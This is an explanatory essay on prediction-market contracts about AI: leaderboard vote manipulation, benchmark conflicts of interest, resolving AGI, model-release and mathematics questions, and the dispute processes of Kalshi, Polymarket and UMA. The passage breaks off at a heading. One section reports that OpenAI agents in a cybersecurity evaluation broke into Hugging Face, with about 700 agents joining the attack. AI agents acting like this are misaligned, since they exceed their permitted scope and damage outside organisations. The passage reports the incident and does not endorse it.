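People who don't work for a developer can try to influence the ranking by voting dishonestly. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated how many votes this would take. Arena's three founders co-wrote the paper. The team used an offline copy of the system with 1.7 million past votes. They simulated an attacker who wanted to move one model and could recognise its answers 95% of the time, and they recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 prompts. With no defences in place, roughly a thousand dishonest votes could alter the ranking.

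The attacker needed many more prompts than votes because the chosen model appeared in only a small share of the comparisons. In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, the attack took about 700 votes but 45,000 prompts. That much activity is easier to notice than 700 votes.

The team's defences make an attack more expensive. Logins raise the price of each account, and limits on activity per account force an attacker to get more accounts. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to stop bots, add a cost to each action. Arena can also look for users whose votes differ from the usual pattern. The team also tested publishing slightly randomised scores to make it harder for attackers to imitate honest voters. Randomising scores would be a bad idea on a leaderboard that settles bets, since the noise could determine the winner. When the study came out, Arena already had bot protection, rate limits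 and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. It said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues found that rankings of this type could still be manipulated through votes, the choice of prompts and the entry of extra models. They used a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models and did not test the live site. The number of dishonest votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the board. Arena's text board has more than five million votes, so it should be much harder to manipulate than the code and search boards, whose totals are closer to that of the test set. A new model on the text board is still vulnerable because it may have only 1,000 votes.

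The same team found that including one family of models could move unrelated models by up to four places. Arena's decisions about which models to add and retire can therefore change the order even if everyone acts in good faith. As a defence, the team tried giving more weight to wins by strong models. The largest gain from adding extra models then fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly.

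### When manipulation pays

Whatever the source, a simple test shows whether a contract gives someone a reason to manipulate it. A trader who buys *q* contracts at an average price of *p* dollars gains 1 − *p* on each if they win. If the manipulation is sure to work, it pays when

*q*(1 − *p*) > *C*,

where *C* is the full cost of moving the source, including the risk of punishment.

Suppose a trader spends $2,000 on 20,000 contracts at 10 cents each, betting on the model in second place. If the model finishes first, the trader makes a profit of $18,000, so manipulation is profitable if pushing the model into first place costs $5,000. At 90 cents, the same number of contracts would bring a profit of only $2,000, which is less than the manipulation costs. But success is rarely certain. If the attempt raises the model's chance of winning only to 30%, the contracts bought at 10 cents are worth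 $6,000 on average. After paying $2,000 for them and $5,000 for the attempt, the trader expects to lose $1,000.

Thin trading limits *q*, because a large buyer uses up the cheapest offers. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 contracts at 10 cents, 2,000 at 20 cents and 2,000 at 40 cents. Buying all 5,000 costs $1,300 and brings a profit of at most $3,700, which doesn't cover the cost of a $5,000 manipulation. Many AI contracts are this small or smaller. Struct recorded $594 in trades by 19 people on whether ByteDance would have the top model by the end of 2026, compared with $1.83 million on Anthropic in the June contest. But a patient trader can build a position over weeks, so the offers on any one day understate how large *q* can get.

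A position limit caps *q*, the number of contracts that one trader may hold. If the limit is 5,000, one account can't make more than $5,000, whatever the price. A trader can get around the limit by using several accounts or buying related contracts elsewhere. Kalshi, Polymarket and Robinhood have all settled contracts on Arena's ranking, so *q* should include every contract that the same change in the ranking would affect.

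*C* varies widely from person to person. An outsider needs accounts and time, while an Arena employee might only have to delay a listing and risk getting caught. As with release dates, the bets matter mainly to individual employees and outsiders, because a developer already wants first place for the publicity and customers it brings.

### Single snapshots and averages

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts show what can happen when *C* is low. An "Up" contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at or above its starting price. Until August 2026, Polymarket compared a single price snapshot at the start with another at the end, so anyone who could move Bitcoin's price for a few seconds could change the result.

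Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of such manipulation. After the contracts launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before settlement. Part of the price change reversed within ten seconds, which wouldn't happen if the trades reflected real news. They labelled the 10% of periods with the most lopsided late trading as manipulated. When late trading in those periods went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such favourites in normal periods.

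The team attributes $8.2 million in profits over two months to 821 of about 243,000 accounts. The figure probably includes some lucky traders' profits, because an account had to make at least $2,000 in the manipulated periods to count as a manipulator. The defeats of near-certain favourites are better evidence of manipulation, since the team picked the periods without looking at who won.

Polymarket then switched to settling on average prices, and from 14 August it averaged over the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the switch began, a 90% favourite lost 27% of the time when late trading went against it. In the 79 days from 14 August, it lost 2.5% of the time, close to the 2.0% in normal periods. Dai and colleagues also report that the suspected manipulators' profits in such periods fell from $7.4 million to $8,000.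 Some of that fall is unsurprising, because any group picked for its past winnings will tend to do worse later, and only 323 of the 921 accounts were still trading. Longer contracts also seem to help, since the late imbalance rose by only 7% in fifteen-minute contracts.

Monthly leaderboard contests also settle on a snapshot. Suppose a contest instead averaged the noon scores from the last five days. Model A scores 1,540 every day, while model B scores 1,530 for four days and 1,550 on the last. B wins on the snapshot, but A wins on the average, by 1,540 to 1,534. Averaging would protect traders from a brief error on the page, a last-minute change of method, or a burst of fake votes that Arena soon removes.

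Averaging would help less here than it did with Bitcoin. A price push fades quickly, so holding the price up for a full minute costs more than holding it up for ten seconds. Fake votes keep their full weight until Arena finds them, so they would affect every day of the average if they were cast early enough. Averaging also does nothing about private testing or models tuned to please voters, because those advantages don't disappear after a day.

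Averaging also changes the question. If a model comes out two days before the deadline, the rules must either exclude it or average its two days of scores. Excluding it would stop a developer from winning with a last-minute release, but the contract would no longer show who was ahead at the end of the month. An average over three to five days still seems worth trying in the monthly contests. A contract on whether any model reaches 1,550 could require the score to hold for three days in a row.

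### Tests that developers fund or see in advance

If a benchmark has fixed questions, a developer that sees them early can prepare for them. The best-known dispute is about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

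Anyone who bet on FrontierMath scores before the disclosure was missing a relevant fact that people at OpenAI and Epoch knew, though that fact isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of the problems. A contract on FrontierMath therefore has to specify who runs the test.

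When Arena tests an unreleased model, it also gives the developer data from the conversations. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tests. LMArena replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to the live ranking. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment is still good evidence that access to a test's questions can raise a model's score on similar questions without improving it much elsewhere.

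### Possible remedies

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with LIBOR, an interest rate used to settle trillions of dollars in contracts. Banks submitted false figures for it, partly to help their own traders. In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a global body of market regulators, responded with 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Under these principles, whoever runs a benchmark should manage and disclose conflicts of interest, set up an oversight body, publish the method, consult on major changes, keep records, handle complaints and undergo audits.

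Arena already does some of this: it has published its ranking code and logs changes to its method. But it releases only a fraction of its data, so an outsider can't recompute the table that settled a contract. An independent auditor with access to all the votes could recompute it without publishing users' conversations. Following all the principles would be hard for a small academic benchmark, but a company with $100 million in annual sales can afford an audit.

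Disclosing who paid for a benchmark takes almost no effort and should happen before a venue lists contracts on the results. Disclosure lets traders account for the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Keeping some questions secret from developers helps more, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. This protection weakens with use, because a developer may be able to record the questions when the benchmark runs on its servers. Secrecy also makes the score harder for outsiders to check, so an independent party should hold a copy of the questions.

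A trading ban on the source's staff targets the people who can most easily move the result. Kalshi already bans employees of the source agency from trading. A ban should also cover contractors, people who write test questions and anyone who receives private scores. It wouldn't stop outside voters, so a cap on *q*, the number of contracts each person can hold, is more useful for them. If moving a leaderboard would cost an outsider at least $5,000, a limit of 5,000 contracts per person, counted across all related markets, removes the profit. Contracts on boards with fewer votes should have lower limits, because those boards are cheaper to move.

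## How can outcomes that need judgement be resolved?

No leaderboard shows whether a company has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as a person. There is also no official list of model releases, mathematical discoveries or accidents caused by AI. A contract on any of these therefore has to name someone whose statement will decide the outcome.

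| Source | Who controls it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | The company the bet is about | None |
| Press reports | Editors, who often rely on the developer | Hours or days |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, if the developer grants access | Weeks |
| Regulator or court | Officials and judges | Months or years |
| Named expert panel | Whoever picks the members | Set by the rule |

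The best resolution source depends on the question. A developer is a good source on whether its model is on sale, but a poor one on whether the model did harm.

### Was the model released?

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was working on a model called Astra, without giving a release date or mentioning the name GPT-6. Kalshi ran two sets of contracts on the model. One paid if OpenAI released "a model called GPT-6 or greater" before a given date, and the other paid if it released Astra under any name. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) compared their prices on the afternoon of 2 September. For release before 1 October, the GPT-6 contract cost about 88 cents and the Astra contract about 98.5 cents. Dividing the first by the second gives an 89% chance that the model would carry the GPT-6 name. The GPT-6 contract had fallen as low as 17 cents that morning and was above 80 by 12:30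 p.m., although OpenAI published nothing that day. The Astra contract stayed above 90 cents, so the swing came from traders changing their minds about the model's name.

OpenAI launched "GPT-6 Astra" the next day, which satisfied both naming rules. It is less clear whether it released the model that day. Willison (2026) quotes the company in *GPT‑6 Astra* as "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations", with paying customers to follow over the coming days. Polymarket had a contract on release by 3 September, priced at 85.5% the day before. The contract's rule, in Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), required that the general public have access by that date. On a literal reading, the launch met that condition only if ordinary customers got access before midnight, so a trader who predicted the launch date correctly could still have lost.

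Polymarket's rule for the next version, in *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), is more precise. An open beta or open waitlist counts, but private access and a placeholder name on OpenAI's website don't. An earlier rule, in Struct's *Will GPT-6 be released by June 30, 2026?*, also counted any product "recognized as a successor to GPT-5", but didn't specify who had to recognise it. If OpenAI had sold the model as just "Astra", traders could have reasonably argued for either outcome.

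Private access can last for months. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners in a security programme in April 2026, according to Orrery (2026), a site that tracks prediction markets. Polymarket's rule, given in Struct's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, excludes private access, so companies could use a model before it counted as released under the contract.

The developer's announcement works well here because it is immediate and anyone can check it by trying to use the model. Relying on it also gives the developer little extra power, since the developer decides when to release the model regardless of the contract's source.

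### Why a release needs a single date

Venues usually list release contracts as a ladder, with the same question repeated for several deadlines. Around mid-August, Polymarket's ladder gave Astra a 13% chance of release by 31 August, 40% by 15 September, 78% by 30 September and 89% by 31 October.

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, October 2026) shows how to separate two forecasts that such prices combine. The price for the last deadline, π, is the probability that the event happens by then. Dividing the price for an earlier deadline by π gives G, the probability that the event happens by the earlier deadline if it happens by the last one. For Astra, π was 0.89 and the price for 15 September was 0.40, so G was 0.40/0.89, or about 0.45.

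The model came out between 31 August and 15 September, a window to which the ladder gave a probability of 0.40 − 0.13 = 0.27. The forecast's log score splits into one part for whether and one for when:

log₂ 0.27 = log₂ 0.89 + log₂ (0.27/0.89)

−1.89 = −0.17 − 1.72

A perfect forecast would score zero, so nearly all of the traders' error was about the date. One model is weak evidence, but the study is consistent with it. The team applied the method to ladders on geopolitical conflicts and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. One day before an unscheduled event, the price was on the right side of 50% in 56% of cases. For central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knows, it was on the right side in all 51 cases. The study did not cover AI releases, whose dates are known in advance only to some of the developer's staff.

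Traders nevertheless bet heavily on dates. When Fan and colleagues split each account's gains and losses in the same way, $836 million came from bets on when an event would happen and $662 million from bets on whether it would. If a rule defines the event well but leaves its date vague, much of the money is still in doubt.

Events can be hard to date. The team began with 256 events, mostly strikes, ceasefires and the like, and dropped 48 because it couldn't pin down the time of the first qualifying report or because that time conflicted with the market. A staged launch is even harder to date because each stage has its own date. A contract can avoid the problem by naming one public act, such as "the first time that any paying US customer can select the model without applying for access", and using it for every deadline in the ladder.

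### Has a company reached AGI?

Most cash contracts on AGI resolve on what a company announces. Kalshi's rule, as given in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays Yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only resolution source. Struct records a Polymarket version for 2026 that also accepts an announcement by "an official representative" and uses credible press reports as a second source.

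On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to triggering them. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reporters at a briefing asked Brockman whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. He said "I think it might be about this model" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a New Stack report that someone also asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

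Brockman's statement that an era has begun is better read as a No on Polymarket, because it doesn't announce that OpenAI has created AGI. A Yes holder still has an argument, since Brockman is plainly an official representative. Kalshi's broader contract, as described in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, leaves less room for argument because the company must explicitly state that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases like "AGI-level" don't count.

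That contract is easy to settle, but it covers any company that at least two of the listed news organizations have profiled, so a struggling start-up could trigger it with a press release. In one snapshot, traders gave it a 73% chance of paying before 2031. That figure is a forecast of whether a company will claim to have AGI, not whether AGI will exist.

A company's reasons for announcing AGI can also change. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies said that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, but they named no members. The clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Until then, an announcement could have cost Microsoft billions and started a legal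 fight, but afterwards it was mostly a matter of publicity. The odds of an announcement could therefore rise sharply without any change in the technology.

Metaculus took a different approach in its long-running question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It requires one system to meet four criteria:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who can send text, images and audio try to tell it from a person.
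- It assembles a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks. A company could therefore settle it by credibly stating that its system meets all four criteria, but not with a slogan. The exam questions and coding problems in the criteria looked hard in 2020 but are easy for current models, so the question is now largely a forecast about robots and about whether anyone will organise the Turing test.

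### Did an AI solve the Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, is to determine whether smooth flows always stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can blow up under a smooth outside force, which the official problem statement allows. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that its AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify.

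On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of blow-up with no outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) reports that they relied heavily on AI and that their proof also has a computer-checkable version.

Suppose two venues had asked "Will AI solve Navier–Stokes by 31 December 2026?" under these rules:

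**Rule A.** Yes if a computer-checked proof that settles the Clay Institute's problem is public by the deadline, and AI agents found it.

Under **Rule B**, the market resolves Yes if a computer-checked proof of blow-up with no outside force is public by the deadline and no human mathematician worked on the proof.

Rule A resolved to Yes on 8 September. Rule B is still at No, because the September proof uses an outside force and two mathematicians worked on the November one. Both rules are reasonable. The first follows the official problem, while the second requires the harder theorem and an AI that works alone. Anyone who saw only the title would think the venues disagreed about the facts.

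The dispute over credit doesn't affect either rule, but it would affect many others. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The two sides agree on part of the timeline. Buckmaster says, in a statement quoted by Willison, that OpenAI sent its first prompt after news of the pair's work had reached it. OpenAI says it began after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. If a rule required the AI to work "without access to unpublished human results", the answer would depend on training data and logs that only OpenAI holds. A contract on which company's AI solved the problem first would be no easier to resolve, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

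Lean is an excellent resolution source for the mathematics itself, because anyone can rerun the check and no company controls the answer. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem in the contract, and Lean can't show who had the key idea.

The other sources are either quick or authoritative. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) came out on the day of the announcement. The Clay Institute awards the prize only once a solution has appeared in a refereed journal or similar, at least two years have passed and mathematicians broadly accept it, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026). A contract on the prize therefore couldn't pay out on OpenAI's proof before September 2028. The only Millennium prize awarded so far, for Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, came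 more than seven years after his first paper on it appeared online.

### Did an AI cause an incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. This appears to resolve a contract on whether an AI would "cause" a security breach in 2026 as Yes, but a No holder could argue that OpenAI caused the breach by giving the agents the task and failing to contain them. In its lawsuit of 16 November, California similarly alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI*).

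The sources work at very different speeds. OpenAI could have confirmed the break-in as soon as it knew, but a developer has a strong incentive to play down its own accident. METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation in August (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*) and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. An investigator like METR still depends on the developer's records of what the agents did. A court ruling on responsibility could take years.

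A contract can't settle on regulators' records that traders aren't allowed to read, and these records are often closed to the public. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but it exempts the reports from public-records requests.

Press reports can be used to resolve these outcomes, though early ones can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Kalshi contract on the size of the Oscars audience that settled on a New York Times figure, which the newspaper replaced with a higher one the next day. First reports of an AI accident are likely to need at least as much correction.

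The easiest fix is to leave the word "cause" out of the contract. A contract could pay if METR or a government agency publishes a finding by a stated date that an AI agent entered another organization's computers without permission. This wording doesn't cover who is to blame, which is a large part of what people want to know, but a court can decide that later without delaying settlement.

### Precision against relevance

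Astral Codex Ten lists questions that important disagreements depend on, including whether scaling will lead to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Venues seldom offer markets on such questions, partly because they are hard to resolve, and instead offer markets on announcements and release dates.

A little arithmetic shows what gets lost. Let *X* be the event that forecasters care about and *R* the event that the contract resolves to Yes. Then

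P(R) = P(R | X) × P(X) + P(R | not X) × P(not X).

Suppose OpenAI has a 40% chance of reaching AGI by some date. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it announces this by then, and if it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that it announces AGI anyway. A contract that pays $1 on an announcement should trade at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 26 cents. If a panel decides instead and is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the price should be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42 cents, which is much closer to the true 40%. With these invented numbers, the panel gives the better forecast even though its decision leaves more room for argument.

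The panel's advantage disappears if traders expect it to be biased or can't guess what it means by AGI. Under the announcement rule, traders know exactly what they are buying, so a venue that depends on trading fees will probably prefer it. Someone who wants to use the price to plan for AGI should prefer the panel, or at least adjust the price for how likely the company is to make an announcement.

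Relying on a "consensus of credible reporting" is a poor compromise unless the rule states which outlets count, how many must agree and by when. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. Most news organizations at first avoided calling one of his jackets a suit, but they began to use the word as his outfits became more suit-like. The people voting on the result switched sides several times before settling on No. Newspapers could easily adopt the term "AGI" just as gradually, even if no single system marks the change.

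### Bundles, panels and partial payouts

A bundle of criteria, like Metaculus's, protects against one bad measure, but its result depends heavily on how many criteria must be met. Suppose three criteria each have a 90% chance of being met by the deadline and the fourth has a 50% chance, all independent. A system then has a 36% chance of meeting all four and an 85% chance of meeting at least three. If all four are required, the bundle is mostly a bet on the hardest one. Requiring only three is safer when one test might become obsolete or never be run.

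A panel of experts can weigh evidence that the contract's drafters didn't foresee. On Metaculus, the question's author picks the experts later, which would be risky with money at stake because traders would be betting partly on who gets picked. A cash contract should name the members and their substitutes before trading starts, bar them from trading, set a date for the vote and require written reasons. Finding members will be hard, since many AI experts work for a developer or own shares in one.

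Some outcomes will remain unclear under any rule. Traders bet $47.3 million on Kalshi and more than $10 million on Polymarket on who would perform at the February 2026 Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced in the halftime show and mouthed the lyrics, but had no microphone. Kalshi's terms excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument, according to the law firm Steptoe, and it was unclear whether Cardi B had sung. Kalshi cited a rule for ambiguous cases and settled at the last price before it paused trading, paying 26 cents on Yes and 74 cents on No. Fortune (2026) reported that Polymarket's contract resolved to Yes and that some traders disputed this. One Kalshi customer who had bet on Yes complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700.

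Someone who had bought 100 Yes contracts at 10 cents made $16 from Kalshi's decision, and someone who had paid 60 cents lost $34. Refunding everyone may sound fairer, but a venue won't hold enough money to do so if contracts have been resold at higher prices. Suppose Ann buys Yes at 30 cents while Bob buys No at 70, and Ann then sells to Carl at 60. Refunding Carl's 60 cents and Bob's 70 takes $1.30, but the venue holds only the $1 that Ann and Bob first paid. It would have to take back Ann's 30-cent profit, which she may already have withdrawn.

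A fixed split of 50 cents each is simple, but it gives anyone whose contracts have fallen to 10 cents a strong reason to argue that the outcome is unclear. Paying the last price removes most of that incentive, since holders get only what they could have sold for. However, it gives traders a reason to move the price just before trading stops, so an average over the previous day would be safer.

A panel's vote could also set a partial payout. If three of five members vote Yes, each Yes contract would pay 60 cents and each No contract 40. Bribing or persuading one member would then move the payout by 20 cents rather than by as much as a dollar. The price would show the share of the panel that traders expect to vote Yes, not the probability of a Yes. That share is a reasonable thing to forecast when experts don't agree on what AGI means.

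## Who decides outcomes today, and what do they stand to gain?

Kalshi's own staff decide the outcomes of its markets. On Polymarket's main site, UMA's token holders have the final say on answers that people challenge repeatedly. Neither of these two main venues leaves outcomes to an independent panel. Shepstone reports in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, a guide last updated in April 2026, that Polymarket US is more like Kalshi because a markets team decides. Different people may therefore decide the same question on the two Polymarket sites.

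### Kalshi's staff decide

Kalshi's markets team checks the source and decides whether the event in the contract has happened. Traders who think the answer is already clear can send a "Request to Settle", but the team doesn't have to act on it. Robinhood, Coinbase and several other apps pass their customers' orders to Kalshi, so its decisions bind those customers too.

The Outcome Review Committee is the internal check on the team. Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) defines it as a committee of the board that determines outcomes, and Kalshi (2025) kept it in the next version of the rulebook. Under the 2024 text, the board can overrule its committees on day-to-day business, and Kalshi's chief executive chairs the board. The committee can catch a careless reading of a leaderboard, but it is part of the same company that made the first decision.

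Traders can't start a review, which is at Kalshi's "sole discretion". Kalshi cites Rule 7.1 for this power in some contracts and Rule 6.3(d) in at least one other. The power ends when Kalshi pays, so it doesn't cover mistakes found later. If Kalshi misread Arena's table at 10 a.m. and paid out at 11, a trader who noticed at noon would have to persuade its staff informally, which according to Shepstone means sending an email or complaining on Discord, a chat service. Shepstone also writes that Kalshi has no formal arbitration process. This seems too strong, since the 2024 rulebook has a chapter on arbitration, but none of the traders in Shepstone's cases appears to have used that process.

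Since November 2024, Kalshi's rules have let it choose a fair split between the two sides if missing data or another problem prevents it from determining the result. In its terms for some abandoned football games, Kalshi pays the "last fair price", which it sets at its own discretion. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a larger case. On 28 February 2026, Kalshi halted a market on Iran with about $21.7 million in trading. It later settled the market at the last price before a death, citing an exception in the market's rules. On 2 March, it filed an amendment that added this exception to the rulebook and allowed the Outcome Review Committee to set a fair value if necessary.

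Kalshi needs some power of this kind, because a source can fail in ways nobody foresaw. But this power means traders can't calculate a "fair" price in advance. Kalshi may also clarify its instructions for reading a source at any time.

### Polymarket's process, step by step

When Polymarket sets up a market, its software usually stores the rules on the blockchain and immediately requests an answer from UMA's oracle, before the outcome is known. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed what happened next for 185,550 questions up to 30 November 2025. Across the newer versions of the software, the median time from this request to the first proposed answer ranged from two to nine days. Much of that time may be spent waiting for the event, so it doesn't measure the oracle's speed.

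After the check time, someone posts the $750 bond and proposes Yes, No or a 50–50 split. If no one challenges the proposal within two hours, the oracle typically records the result in the next ten minutes.

A challenger posts the same bond and loses it if the proposal turns out to be right. Suppose a trader holds *n* contracts that a wrong proposal would make worthless. If the challenge succeeds, the trader gains *n* dollars. If *q* is the chance of success, and ignoring any reward for a successful challenge, it pays to challenge when

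*qn* > 750(1 − *q*), or *q* > 750 / (*n* + 750).

The trader needs to be at least 88% sure of winning with 100 contracts, 43% with 1,000 and 7% with 10,000. The bond therefore discourages small traders with good evidence more than large traders with weak evidence. Small traders could pool their money, but they have only two hours to organise.

The first challenge resets the question and sends the oracle a new request, so one frivolous challenge can't delay a market for days. The next proposal typically arrived within 5 to 50 minutes of the reset, depending on the version. The question goes to UMA's voters only if there is a second challenge.

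To vote, people must stake UMA tokens, which means locking them up and risking the loss of some. Votes count in proportion to stake. Voters submit their votes in secret and reveal them later, which makes it harder to copy others. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share needed to decide an outcome at 65%. Voting takes two to four days. In Nechepurenko's data, the median time from a second challenge to the oracle's result was between 2.8 and 3.7 days.

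Voters who side with the minority or miss the vote lose part of their stake. This is meant to lead people who can't coordinate to pick the truth, because they expect everyone else to pick it. It works if the evidence is clear. But if a voter expects the majority to choose a false answer, the penalty is a reason to choose it too.

Finally, Polymarket's software pays out according to the answer, or 50 cents per contract if the answer is a split. Administrators can also pause a market, reset it or, after a safety period, resolve it by hand. Nechepurenko counted only 17 pauses or flags and ten other administrative events across all 185,550 questions.

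### Who proposes the answers

In August 2025 Polymarket began using the managed version of the oracle, which can limit proposals to an approved list. Nechepurenko found 61,595 requests on this version, but blockchain records don't show which of them enforced the list.

A few addresses made most of the proposals, whether or not the list was in force. In November 2025, 89 addresses made 27,378 proposals on the managed version. The busiest address made 45% of them, and the top five made 71%. Control may be more concentrated than these figures show, since one person can have several addresses. Challenges were more spread out, with 39 addresses making 64 of them.

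Of the first proposals that had settled that month, 99.9% matched the final result, but this figure is partly circular because an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the final result. The challenge rate is more informative. People challenged 144 of 55,132 first proposals (0.26%) on the managed version, compared with 711 of 27,831 (2.6%) on an older version. The lower rate may well reflect experienced proposers making fewer careless mistakes, though the two versions also handled different markets.

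### Who can change the meaning of a question

Polymarket's clarifications are notes attached to a question on the blockchain. Anyone can attach one, but only those from the question's creator count. Nechepurenko found 1,570 updates to the rules, of which at least 1,549 came from the question's creator. These affected 1,350 questions, fewer than 1% of the total.

The table shows when the creators' clarifications arrived. It pairs each one with every oracle request for the same question, so a clarification can appear more than once if a challenge led to a reset.

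| Time of the clarification | Pairs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the first request | 58 | 3.4% |
| After the request, before the first proposal | 1,426 | 83.3% |
| After the first proposal, before a challenge or the end of the window | 17 | 1.0% |
| After a reset, before the next proposal | 99 | 5.8% |
| After the next proposal | 60 | 3.5% |
| After the oracle's result | 51 | 3.0% |

The request usually goes out when the market is set up, so the 83% row mostly covers the period in which people trade and nobody has yet proposed an answer. A clarification at that stage can still move money between traders, but they have time to react. The 176 pairs in the next three rows, about 10% of the total, are more worrying because someone had already proposed an answer, and it was usually obvious who would gain from each reading of the rule.

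UMA's voters have never overturned one of these clarifications, according to an analysis that Shepstone cites. So when a question is ambiguous, Polymarket often decides the outcome in practice, even though the formal decision belongs to the voters.

Two markets show how much can depend on who decides the outcome. In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and traders who had bet on an invasion expected to win. Polymarket said the operation didn't meet its rule, which required an attempt to establish control over territory. The market resolved to No after more than $10.5 million in trading. The other market was on whether Donald Trump would say "China" at a crypto summit. He mentioned China, but Polymarket later published a clarification saying this didn't count.

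An AI contract could easily end the same way. If traders had disputed whether Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" counted as an announcement of AGI, Polymarket would probably have settled the matter with a short note.

### How often people dispute an answer

Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%, through November 2025. In the records that Jia and colleagues compiled up to September 2026, the rate is only 0.2%. The two teams assembled their data differently, so the comparison is rough, but the rate seems to have fallen as the number of proposals grew.

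A question hard enough to draw one challenge is also more likely to draw another. Resets after a challenge created 1,477 new requests, and 253 of those (about 17%) were challenged again, compared with 1% of proposals in general.

Most disputes, though, are about timing. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA voting records from before June 2026:

| Voters' decision | Votes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
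| Too early to answer | 1,792 | 54% |
| Yes | 823 | 25% |
| No | 640 | 19% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2% |

"Too early" means the proposer answered before the rules allowed, even if the answer later proves right. If a monthly leaderboard contest is checked at noon, someone who proposes Google as the winner at 11:50 a.m. is too early, however large Google's lead is. Mistakes like this are easy to correct and don't suggest cheating.

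The low dispute rate is mildly reassuring for contracts on Arena's rankings, because anyone can check the page. It's a poor guide to contracts on AGI or AI accidents, because these make up a tiny share of all proposals and people can disagree about them even when they have the same evidence.

### Three settlements that went wrong

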